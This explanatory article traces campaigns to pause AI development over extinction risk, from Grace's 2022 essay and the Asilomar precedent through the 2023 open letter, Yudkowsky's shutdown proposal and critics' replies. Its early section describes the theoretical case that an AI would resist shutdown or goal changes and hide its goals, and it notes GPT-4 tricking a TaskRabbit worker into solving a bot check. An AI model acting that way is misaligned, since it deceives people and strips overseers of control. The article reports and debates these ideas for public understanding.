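# Calls to pause AI development over extinction risk: the campaigns of 2023, their decline and their return

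## Extinction risk and proposals to slow AI before 2023

Calls to pause AI development are demands that companies or governments stop building the most capable AI systems, either for a fixed period or until someone can show that going further is safe. Campaigners' reasons include job losses and disinformation, but the gravest is extinction risk, the possibility that AI causes the death of all humans. "Existential risk" is broader and includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. The calls reached a wide audience in 2023 through open letters, a one-sentence statement and small street protests. No halt followed, and by early 2025 governments and much of the press had turned their attention elsewhere. Stricter demands came later in 2025, and the calls returned in 2026.

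### How AI could cause extinction

In 1951, decades before modern AI, Alan Turing expected that thinking machines would at some stage take control. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described how this could happen. Designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all such work could design a still better one, which could do the same again. Researchers now call this loop recursive self-improvement. It could lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

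Greater capability matters because humans dominate other animals through intelligence rather than strength. It would be harmless if the machine reliably pursued what people want, but training does not guarantee this. Engineers start with a network of random numerical connections and run a process that repeatedly adjusts the numbers towards whatever scores well, rather than writing the system's behaviour line by line. This process selects for good behaviour during training, which more than one goal can produce. A system with the intended goal may behave the same as one whose goal only overlaps with it until circumstances change. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend.

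In ordinary software, a wrong goal is a bug that people can fix. But a system that can plan has a reason, even without malice or a built-in survival instinct, to stop people from switching it off or changing its goals, because either would leave it less able to achieve almost any goal it has. This hardly matters while the system is weak. Once it can outmanoeuvre people, it could hide its goals until they can no longer stop it, and humans might then die because the system has other uses for the land, energy and materials they depend on.

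Each step in this argument has its critics. Yann LeCun, for many years the chief AI scientist at Meta, holds that machines will have no drive to preserve themselves unless someone programs it in. Before 2023 the argument was also entirely about systems that nobody had built, so it was hard to test and people could easily dismiss it.

### What a halt would cover

A proposal to stop dangerous AI systems has to specify which systems it covers. The usual target is the frontier model, a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. Nobody can measure a model's capability in advance, so proposals often use training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train it. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) called this a good proxy for a model's power and suggested that a pause could apply to training runs above some level,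 known as a compute threshold. Such a threshold leaves the great majority of AI work unaffected.

Proposals also differ in how the halt starts and ends. A pause is a temporary stop to training models beyond a stated level. Companies may adopt one voluntarily, or governments may impose one, in which case it is a moratorium. Under a conditional pause, a developer continues training but commits to stop if a model shows specified dangerous abilities before specified safeguards exist. A ban on superintelligence has no end date, and governments would lift it only when stated conditions are met. A pause and a ban differ largely in who bears the burden of proof, which falls on supporters who want to extend a pause when it expires and on developers who want to resume work under a ban.

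### Why so few people asked for a slowdown

A small circle of people took extinction risk seriously before 2023. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, set out the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Eliezer Yudkowsky had worked on the risk for longer at the Berkeley-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the concern credibility among AI researchers. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014, brought such people together with the industry. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) lists the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the physicist Max Tegmark among its founders.

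Before 2023, people who warned that AI could cause human extinction mostly treated the danger as a research problem. Stuart Russell, for example, proposed machines that remain uncertain about what people want. Such a machine would let a person switch it off, on the assumption that the person had information it lacked. The Future of Life Institute's conferences in Puerto Rico in 2015 and California in 2017 took a similar approach, with little discussion of stopping AI development. The California meeting produced 23 voluntary principles for developing AI well.

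Katja Grace, a researcher who knew this community from the inside, thought slowing down AI was close to a taboo subject there. Her essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) collected the reasons people had given her for avoiding it. AI Impacts (2022), the research group that published the essay, counted "18 or so".

Some people argued that if safety-minded people managed to slow AI at all, they would do so in the United States and at the most careful companies, leaving the field to China or to reckless developers. Yudkowsky thought that if the leading laboratories held back, Facebook's laboratory would destroy the world perhaps a year later, because the chips were everywhere and the algorithms kept improving. To many, a worldwide agreement seemed hopeless and convincing politicians hardly easier. Others doubted that delay was desirable, because safety research might work best on systems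 close to the dangerous ones, and advanced AI might protect humanity from other catastrophes.

There was also a social reason not to push for a slowdown. In a post that the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) carried that August, the blogger Scott Alexander asked readers to imagine a "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Greenpeace attended the same parties. He wrote that AI safety worked like that, with two of the biggest safety teams inside DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest developers. Campaigning for a slowdown meant turning on friends whose goodwill seemed the best hope of getting safety work adopted. The researcher Steven Byrnes, whom Grace quotes, expected AI researchers to start seeing safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever".

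Grace also suspected less respectable motives. She thought some people hoped AI would arrive in time to save them from dying of old age, and some found the work too interesting to oppose.

### Grace's answers

She replied to the charge of extremism that societies hold back valuable technologies all the time. Her examples were human cloning, nuclear power, geoengineering and much medical research, including strep A vaccines. US regulators banned human trials of those vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year. Restraint does not always need a treaty, since countries with little else in common have converged on avoiding human cloning. The examples show that societies can resist economic pressure, but because they are all cases where restraint succeeded, they don't show how often it fails.

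Grace examined the race objection most closely, using a simple game. Two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds spends one unit, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten units. If either player builds, there is some chance that both lose everything. With this risk, one player's expected payoffs are as follows.

| Chance of doom if anyone builds | Both build | Only this player builds | Only the rival builds | Nobody builds |
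|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (arms race) | −1 | +9 | −10 | 0 |
| 50% | −6 | −1 | −10 | 0 |
| 100% ("suicide race") | −11 | −11 | −10 | 0 |

Under Grace's payoffs, a player should always build if the chance of doom is below 45 per cent and never build if it is above 90 per cent. At even odds the best move is to copy the rival, so two players who can reassure each other will both abstain. Grace says the numbers are made up, but they show that the disagreement is about how likely doom is, since two developers with the same rival and the same interests will act differently if one thinks doom unlikely and the other expects it.

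Her second model, in which each player divides effort between safety and speed, complicates even that. She set the chance of doom from unaligned AI at only 7 per cent, with a further 7 per cent chance of an irreversibly mediocre future, and assumed that the player's rival spends nothing on safety. The player still did best by putting everything into safety and giving up any chance of winning. That result depends on her assumption that half the benefit of the player's safety work reaches the rival. An imagined opponent in the essay objects that the rival may not use the research.

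Grace answered the worry about betraying friends by arguing that AI researchers have no moral right to endanger the world, and that many of them share the concern. In a survey she cited, the median researcher put the chance of extinction at 5 to 10 per cent. She guessed that persuading about ten laboratory leaders would be enough for a decent slowdown. She thought even a year or two of delay was worth having, because public opinion can change quickly, as it did in February 2020. She also thought that clumsy rules from ignorant regulators would slow AI development perfectly well. This answer is weaker than her others, because a clumsy rule can also slow safety research or fall hardest on the firms that obey it.

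She said the arguments for speed could go either way, and she tentatively favored near-term efforts to slow AI. She objected mainly to a double standard, under which people who would spend fifteen years trying to design a benevolent superintelligence dismissed political coordination as too ambitious.

### The Asilomar precedent

Of the examples on Grace's list, campaigners came to favour the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. The Future of Life Institute cited the conference when asked whether anything like an AI pause had been done before.

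The story starts in 1971, when the laboratory of Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to object, and Berg postponed that step. By 1973 new methods had made splicing far easier, and worried scientists asked the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards. The academy asked Berg to lead a committee, which in July 1974 called on scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment, as Fredrickson recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991). The first type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside cells. Other work with recombinant DNA could continue.

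Histories call this a moratorium, though it was voluntary. By all accounts every laboratory observed it, and it lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 molecular biologists, from a list that Berg finalised, met at the Asilomar conference centre on the Californian coast. On the last morning they voted overwhelmingly for a sentence that ended "the pause is over". Research would resume under containment rules that were stricter for more hazardous experiments, and a few experiments would stay off limits. Four or five people opposed the final statement, including James Watson, who had helped to call the pause. The next day a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the field's main funder, adopted the statement as interim rules. The NIH did not substantially relax them until the end of 1978.

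Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), written for MIRI, had already compared the episode with AI and found that both dangers were novel, speculative and hard to learn about by trial and error. But the biologists faced experiments they could do that same year, and leading figures in the field had raised the alarm themselves. Grace also reports that the astronomer Martin Rees suspected consensus had been easier because the field was small, and that fiercer competition and commercial pressure had since made it harder. In *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (2004), Berg himself was similarly doubtful about repeating the exercise on issues "beset with economic self-interest". His examples were stem cells and genetically modified crops, but the description also fits AI companies, whose core business is training the next model.

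Commercial interests were already present in the 1970s. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) records that Stanford filed for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, midway through the pause, and that scientists at the University of California, San Francisco later broke the rules in the race to clone insulin. Grace had reported that companies followed the guidelines more rigorously than most universities did, though nothing obliged them to. The two findings are compatible, since the breach Yi describes happened at a university. They suggest that firms will accept rules about how to work, but Asilomar offers no evidence on whether firms would accept an order to stop.

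The precedent is also limited because the scientists never had to prolong their pause in response to a lasting danger. The feared organisms never appeared, and Berg accepts that those who saw no risk were right. Grace could not tell whether the scientists would have prolonged the pause, given how much they wanted to return to work and keep outside regulators away. They could also rely on sealed laboratories and bacteria weakened so as not to survive outside, whereas AI developers had no equivalent way to contain a system more capable than themselves.

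Even then, people disputed who should decide. An activist group, Science for the People, sent the conference an open letter demanding public participation and a longer halt, but the participants never formally discussed it. Blue and Hogan see the same fault in the Future of Life Institute's 2017 meeting, which was also held at Asilomar and was open only to invited guests. They also note that Berg's committee called for a pause and a conference together, which gave the pause a purpose and a natural end, whereas the institute held its conference first and asked for a pause more than five years later.

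### ChatGPT and GPT-4

On 30 November 2022, three weeks before Grace published her essay, the San Francisco company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that let anyone with a web browser talk to a large language model. Such models learn to produce text from enormous quantities of existing text. On 14 March 2023 the company released GPT-4, a more capable model. OpenAI's safety documentation described how people could get GPT-4 to trick a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring odd-job help, into solving a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. About a week after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training more powerful models for six months.

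## The open letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) mainly asks every AI laboratory to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter is about two pages long and dated 22 March, but most readers first heard of it on 29 March, when newspapers began to report it.

### The demands

The institute called for the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". If the companies could not arrange it quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. The institute did not say which governments, how long they should wait, or how anyone would check what was happening inside a data centre. Companies could keep selling their existing systems, and nearly all other AI research could continue. The institute wanted researchers to spend the time making existing models more accurate, easier to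 interpret and more trustworthy.

The institute quoted OpenAI to justify the timing. In a recent statement about artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most intellectual work, the company had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit how fast they increased their computing power. "We agree," the institute replied. "That point is now." The quotation helped the institute's case by showing that OpenAI already accepted some kind of limit, but OpenAI had written about slower growth, which falls well short of a halt.

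During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside experts would audit and oversee how companies followed them. Any system that met the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In a footnote, the institute claimed ample legal precedent for this standard. But its example, a set of AI principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, requires only that systems pose no "unreasonable safety risk", which is much easier to meet because it allows some risk, such as that of an ordinary car.

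### Which models the pause covered

The letter gave no test for whether a system was "more powerful than GPT-4", so the Future of Life Institute soon had to explain the phrase. On 31 March it proposed a compute threshold but gave no figure. Choosing one would have been awkward because OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation GPT-4 took.

*Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a Future of Life Institute paper for governments dated 12 April, includes an outside estimate of how much computation GPT-4 had used. Ben Cottier of Epoch, a group that tracks trends in AI, put it at about 700 per cent more than the next largest model, Google's Minerva, and about 7,000 per cent more than OpenAI's earlier GPT-3. If he was roughly right, every other known model was far below the GPT-4 threshold, and the pause would have restricted only OpenAI and the few rivals rich enough to attempt something bigger.

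As the institute acknowledged in the April paper, better algorithms get more ability out of the same amount of computation, so regulators would have had to keep lowering the threshold to catch equally powerful models. A developer can also make a finished model more useful by connecting it to other software, which no threshold on training would catch.

### Rules to outlast the pause

The institute also called for seven lasting measures, all listed in one sentence of the letter. Its April paper turned most of them into recommendations that legislators could use.

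| Measure in the letter | Detail in the April paper |
|---|---|
| New regulatory authorities for AI | National agencies that decide which systems need oversight, require impact assessments and act on the results; eventually an international body |
| Tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power | No access to large amounts of computing power without a risk assessment; identity checks on customers; chips that alert regulators to unauthorised training runs |
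| Ways to recognise synthetic content and trace leaked models | Compulsory watermarks inside models; standards for showing where content came from; laws making chatbots disclose that they are chatbots |
| Auditing and certification | Compulsory independent audits before release, including tests for use in weapons |
| Liability for harm caused by AI | Strict liability for developers of general-purpose systems |
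| Public funding for safety research | At least a quarter of the resources of any new national AI laboratory |
| Institutions to cope with economic and political disruption | No recommendation |

The institute concentrated on computing power because governments can hardly count talent or algorithms, whereas training a model like GPT-4 takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and a small number of firms control their supply. Since 2022 the United States had required licences to export many of these chips, but only to certain countries, so officials knew little about who was assembling large numbers of them within the United States. Some Chinese groups had also got round the rules by renting computing time from cloud providers. The institute therefore proposed the identity checks, which would apply to companies that rent out computing power as well as to those that sell chips.

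Strict liability means that a developer pays for harm even if nobody can prove negligence. The institute thought ordinary rules would work poorly for systems that their own makers do not fully understand, because a victim could not easily tell whether the developer, the company deploying the system or the user was at fault. It also wanted to change what companies spent money on. By its figures, private investors put nearly $100 billion into AI in 2022, while only about 100 people worldwide worked full time on AI safety, a number it conceded was probably low.

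The institute meant these recommendations to apply whether or not the laboratories paused, and admitted that governments might not carry them all out within six months. A pause would "hold the moving target still" while they started. This explains why legislators would want more time, but gives no reason to expect them to be ready when training resumed. Elsewhere in the paper, the institute described the pause as lasting until the laboratories had protocols that ensured safety beyond a reasonable doubt. On that reading, six months was a minimum, and developers had to prove they had met this standard before resuming training. This took the request some way towards the bans that campaigners later demanded.

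### Extinction among other worries

The letter's best-known passage is a series of four questions: whether people should let machines flood their "information channels with propaganda and untruth"; whether they should automate all jobs, including the fulfilling ones; whether they should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us"; and whether they should risk losing control of their civilisation.

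The letter's questions begin with disinformation and unemployment. The last two come close to extinction, but the word does not appear in the letter, and "existential risk" appears only in the titles of works cited in a footnote. That footnote lists Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* alongside a study of how language models might affect jobs and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known paper on the social harms of large language models. Reuters reported in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that four experts objected after finding their work cited in the letter.

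The institute's own publicity was similar. Akhil (2023), in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, listed harms including discrimination, autonomous weapons, intellectual property theft and environmental damage, and summed up the message as "Our societies need time to adapt". The institute was a little more direct about extinction in its April paper. It warned that AI systems might pursue goals that place negligible value on human safety or even on "human existence", and cited a 2022 survey of more than 700 AI experts, in which nearly half gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI, such as human extinction.

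The letter's range of concerns helped the institute win support from people who had little interest in superintelligence, but it also made the pause harder to defend. Halting training for six months would do nothing about systems already on sale, such as GPT-4, which could still be used to write propaganda. The pause made most sense as a response to the dangers of more powerful models, but the letter's readers found those dangers the hardest to believe in.

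### Drafting, leak and signatures

Staff at the institute wrote the letter. They consulted Stuart Russell, the heads of several non-profits concerned with AI, and Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who had won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks. The other signatories learned of the letter only when the institute asked them to sign.

The institute had planned to check names before publishing the letter widely, but someone shared it on social media while it was still under embargo, and pranksters added false signatures. The news site Pirate Wires found Bill Gates and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, at the top of the list. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped run the institute, confirmed that both signatures were fake and said that his staff had removed them and tightened their checks. Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'...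 Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* reported two more false names, the Chinese president Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, who publicly opposed the letter.

Bengio and Russell headed the list of genuine signatories, followed by the businessman Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The economist Daron Acemoglu signed, as did Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI made image-generating models. The Future of Life Institute's May 2023 list of leading signatories also includes three research scientists at DeepMind, one of whom, Victoria Krakovna, had co-founded the institute. It includes nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI researchers. Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute.

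The best figure for the number of signatories is 31,810, shown by the institute's counter on the letter's web page in August 2026. Earlier reports vary widely. Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 on 29 March. Two days later, Reuters reported more than 1,800, while the institute claimed over 30,000 in its newsletter. The institute then gave the number as "over 20,000" in April and 27,565 on 5 May. The early total probably included names that nobody had yet checked, which might also explain a figure of 50,000 that circulated that spring.

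### Why people signed

People could sign the letter without expecting a pause, or even wanting one. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, asked early signatories about this for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where both were students. They emailed 143 people, starting with the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and adding nearly every early signatory with a link to MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories in person.

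Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter evoke. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the institute had asked for the wrong thing for the wrong reasons. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

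The signatories who were interviewed wanted the letter to be noticed. Peter Reiner, a professor of psychiatry, thought that it gave cautious companies an excuse to go slowly. Alan Winfield, who studies robot ethics, hoped to reach regulators and said that a thousand signatures would make no difference on their own. Others hoped to reach the public. Most mentioned lost jobs, and many talked about misinformation, the power of a few large companies or the use of AI in war. Several were appalled by the engineering practices. Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning (training a system through rewards), pointed out that civil engineers do not test a new kind of bridge by building one and letting the public try it.

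A few did fear extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity, and considered any system beyond GPT-4 unsafe to develop.

The sample is too small and too unusual to describe the signatories as a whole. Only about a quarter of the people contacted replied, and people from MIT were heavily overrepresented. The institute had also personally recruited many of the early signatories, who may have differed from the tens of thousands who later found the letter online. Struckman and Kupiec admit to "unabashed sampling bias" and note that the paper had not been peer-reviewed. But the interviewees approved how the paper presents them, so they probably did hold the views it reports.

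The finding has some support from inside the Future of Life Institute. When the six months ran out, the institute collected comments from prominent signatories in *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). Jaan Tallinn, one of its founders, said there that he had supported the letter to make experts' growing fears known and to see how people responded. The number of signatures is therefore decent evidence of alarm about the speed of AI development, but poor evidence of how many people feared extinction or thought a pause was the answer.

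### Yudkowsky's call for a shutdown

Eliezer Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. His colleague Nate Soares, the executive director of MIRI, did sign, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that a six-month pause would be better than nothing. But in an essay that TIME published on 29 March, he argued that if anyone built an AI much smarter than people under anything like present conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die".

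Yudkowsky had two objections to a short pause. AI had taken more than 60 years to reach its current abilities, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. Researchers would also have to succeed at the first serious attempt, he argued, because nobody would survive a failure to learn from it. Meanwhile, a laboratory might cross the critical line without noticing, since nobody could calculate in advance where it lay. He saw no plan for these problems. OpenAI intended to have a future AI do the alignment research, and he wrote that DeepMind had no plan at all.

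Yudkowsky therefore wanted a worldwide, indefinite moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. States would shut down the big computing clusters and track every graphics processing unit (GPU) sold, since these chips are used for training. They would also cap the computing power a developer could use on a single system, and lower the cap as algorithms improved. Lowering the cap would address the weakness of a fixed threshold, a problem the institute had recognised but not solved.

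The essay became notorious for its proposals on enforcement. If a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster, he wrote, other states should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". They should also treat preventing extinction by AI as more important than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and accept some risk of one. A reporter raised the essay at a White House press briefing. Many readers thought the essay recommended nuclear strikes, and over the next two days he clarified that he meant conventional strikes, carried out even if the target country threatened nuclear retaliation, and that he supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first.

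He also denied calling for violence. He argued that every law and every enforceable treaty ultimately rests on force, and that he had merely been open about the consequences. He granted that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, and that attacking a country outside the agreement would be extraordinary. As a precedent, he cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak nuclear reactor. The comparison is imperfect because Iraq had no nuclear weapons with which to respond.

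Yudkowsky's conclusion follows fairly directly from his premise. A government nearly certain of extinction would have reason to accept a serious risk of war to avoid it, but one that put the chance at a few per cent would find that risk much harder to justify. Most of the people Struckman and Kupiec interviewed were far less certain of extinction than Yudkowsky was. He did not expect governments to adopt his plan. "I expect that we all die," he wrote in the last of his clarifications.

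Within a week, the public heard two quite different proposals. The institute asked companies to pause for six months and left the details to be settled, while Yudkowsky described an enforcement system in some detail and set no end date. Later campaigns for a ban borrowed more from his proposal than from the letter, although most left out the airstrikes.

### What the laboratories did

No leading laboratory announced a pause. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune reported on the letter on 29 March. Altman gave the most substantial answer, speaking by video to an event at MIT on 13 April. SiliconANGLE (2023) quotes him as complaining that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He said an earlier version had claimed that OpenAI was already training GPT-5, and replied, "We are not and won't for some time."

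By its own account, OpenAI was not then training the model that the institute most wanted to prevent. But the institute had asked for a public commitment that outsiders could verify, and Altman had only described current plans, which the company could change at any time. He also mentioned that OpenAI had held GPT-4 back for six months after training it. That delay gave the company time to test a finished model, but the letter was about whether to train the next one at all.

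Altman's complaint that the letter lacked technical nuance had some substance. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* reports him saying that OpenAI was doing "other things on top of GPT-4" that raised their own safety issues, and that the letter had left these out. At the same event he said that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that developers would improve models in other ways, according to AIwire (2023). If so, a limit on the size of training runs would have missed much of the progress to come. The argument also suited a company that did not want such a limit, and Altman did not use it to propose a better one.

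The industry also kept building larger systems. By 30 May the Future of Life Institute (2023) saw "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown" and thought that competition had intensified. On the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre (2024) found in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had, if anything, sped up and were investing vast sums in infrastructure to train still larger systems. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

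Musk, the best-known businessman among the signatories, was by then a competitor. He had registered an AI company in Nevada on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before the date on the letter, and he presented it publicly as xAI in July. Critics considered this hypocritical, but someone who wants every company to stop can still decide to build while the others carry on, as a player in Katja Grace's game does when the odds of doom are even. Musk also stood to gain from the pause he had endorsed, however, because it would have held back the leading companies while leaving a new one free to train anything up to the level of GPT-4. The institute maintained that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. xAI released its first chatbot, Grok, in November 2023, less than eight months after the letter.

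## Whether the danger justified a pause

Many AI researchers did not believe that the next generation of models might be dangerous enough to justify a pause. Some thought the letter ignored the harm AI was already doing and exaggerated what the models could do. Others expected superintelligence to take decades, so they thought a pause would have serious drawbacks and prevent nothing.

### Harms already happening

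Gebru, Bender and colleagues, whose paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* the letter had cited, were among the letter's first critics. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), they wrote that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way. They said that companies were exploiting workers and taking other people's data to build their products, that synthetic media was spreading, and that a few people were gaining too much power. They blamed longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority, and called it a dangerous ideology because it ignores what AI systems do to people today.

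They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and model designs and hold them accountable for what their systems produce. They also rejected the idea that society must adapt to whatever the companies build. They saw the race for larger models as a series of choices made for profit, and thought that arguing about its speed missed the point. They wanted artists, gig workers and the people who filter disturbing output to have a say. One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

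The letter did address some of these harms, contrary to the charge. It proposed watermarks and other ways to trace synthetic media, and Gebru and her co-authors agreed with that proposal. But they were right that the pause itself would have addressed none of these harms, because it would have left every existing product on sale.

The Future of Life Institute replied that present and future dangers were "not mutually exclusive challenges". It pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act, for action by US regulators against misleading claims about AI, and for arms control on autonomous weapons. One organisation can work on both kinds of danger, but public debate may not have room for both. *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* (2023), a Nature editorial published in June, argued that it did not. The editorial also warned that talk of all-powerful machines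 encourages countries to race for them, and lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, later tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. Participants in the first and third were American, and those in the second were split evenly between Americans and Britons. Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ only in content. Participants then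 rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

The existential headlines raised concern about existential risk. Ratings of AI's capability to cause such a disaster rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms did not reliably fall, and in the first experiment people who read the existential headlines rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms. In the second experiment, one result favoured the critics, with existential headlines lowering the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This effect narrowly missed statistical significance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, and it disappeared when they repeated the measurement in the third experiment, with 4,800 people.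 Participants in that experiment also thought present harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

This is good evidence that a person can worry about both. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a legislature's time and a foundation's money are limited in a way that concern is not, and because five headlines are little exposure compared with months of news coverage.

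### Whether the letter exaggerated

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, thought the letter raised the right subjects but misidentified the dangers. In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, a March 2023 post on their blog AI Snake Oil, they matched each of the letter's questions about propaganda, jobs and loss of control with a problem that already existed.

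On propaganda, they argued that the hard part had always been getting people to read disinformation, not writing it. They were more worried about people trusting a chatbot that produces plausible sentences, true or not. The technology site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial advice articles and later found errors in 41. On jobs, they expected companies to gain power over workers well before machines replaced everyone. Workers who filtered toxic text for ChatGPT had earned less than $2 an hour. On losing control of civilisation, they worried instead about assistants with access to personal data, which attackers could hijack without any advance in the models.

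Narayanan and Kapoor called the letter "criti-hype", criticism that advertises the thing it attacks. The institute had cited OpenAI's own paper as evidence that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", at a time when many people were excited about GPT-4's performance on exams for lawyers and doctors. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that passing a test written for humans is little evidence that a model can do the job. They also feared that the hype would help the companies by making their products look otherworldly and giving them an excuse for secrecy. OpenAI had already cited the risk of disinformation as one reason for disclosing so little about GPT-4.

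The institute answered that no law of nature prevented machines from matching people at almost any task, and that leading scientists considered it achievable. "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this," it added, but if it was right, the consequences would be profound. It also mentioned researchers who had used a drug-discovery model to design new biochemical weapons. That was an odd example, because the model was nothing like GPT-4 and the pause would not have applied to it.

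Narayanan and Kapoor made the stronger case about GPT-4. Their doubts do not apply to the models of late 2026, which often finish programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Because these models can do more, people give them far more access and far more tasks, which makes Narayanan and Kapoor's point about hijacked assistants more pressing.

Their argument about policy depends less on what the models can do. They thought the letter treated AI as something governments could contain, like nuclear weapons or human cloning. But language models were much cheaper to build, and the knowledge was already widespread. A compressed version of Meta's LLaMA, which they put in the same class as GPT-3, could run on a 2020 laptop. They preferred product safety and consumer protection law, with different rules for a search engine and a medical tool. Such laws would suit most of the harms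 they listed but would do less about a model that is dangerous before anyone sells it, which was what the letter's more worried signatories had in mind.

### How far off superintelligence was

Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, accepted that machines would eventually outdo people in every domain, but thought it would take decades. They explained why in an online conversation in April 2023, published as the transcript *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*.

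LeCun said that language models were fluent and that people mistake fluency for intelligence. He contrasted a teenager, who learns to drive in about 20 hours, with a large model, whose training text would take a person some 22,000 years to read at eight hours a day. He said these systems "can't really plan at all", and he therefore thought it premature to work on their safety, like designing seat belts before anyone has invented the car. Ng imagined another 30 to 50 years of work and could not see how a six-month pause would help with the rest of that time.

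This part of their case has held up worst. AI systems now routinely do a day's worth of programming, which requires some planning. LeCun was partly right that progress would take more than training larger models on more text, because developers later trained models to work through problems step by step before answering. But that change came within about two years. He also gave the example that robots can't load a dishwasher, which is little reassurance if the worry is a system that writes software and does research.

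LeCun did not object to governments regulating products, but he called a delay to research "a new wave of obscurantism". He compared it to the Ottoman Empire's ban on the printing press, which he said had turned a leading scientific power into a backwater. Stuart Russell complained in the World Economic Forum's *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About* that people were misreading the letter as a ban on AI research. LeCun also undercut his own distinction between products and research when he described OpenAI's work as product development, no longer research, and conceded that stopping product development was at least open to discussion.

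When an audience member asked what would justify a pause, LeCun said that if a small trial revealed real harm, the company should stop deploying that product. Engineers had made cars and aircraft safer this way, one accident at a time. The method works when the first accidents are small enough to survive, but Yudkowsky expected the first failure of superhuman AI to kill everyone. The dispute therefore depends on whether such a failure is possible.

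LeCun thought the danger did not justify a pause. He said that humans seek dominance because they evolved as a social species, and that engineers could simply build machines without that urge. He thought it very unlikely that people clever enough to build a superintelligence would be too stupid to give it good objectives. Those who feared extinction thought that a system could resist being switched off even if it had no urge to dominate. Neither side could settle the disagreement with evidence from GPT-4.

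Ng said that no government could have recalled the Asilomar scientists' organisms after an escape, but a government can order an AI company to shut down its servers. That would stop a model that runs only in its maker's data centre, but not one that people have already copied onto their laptops, as Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out.

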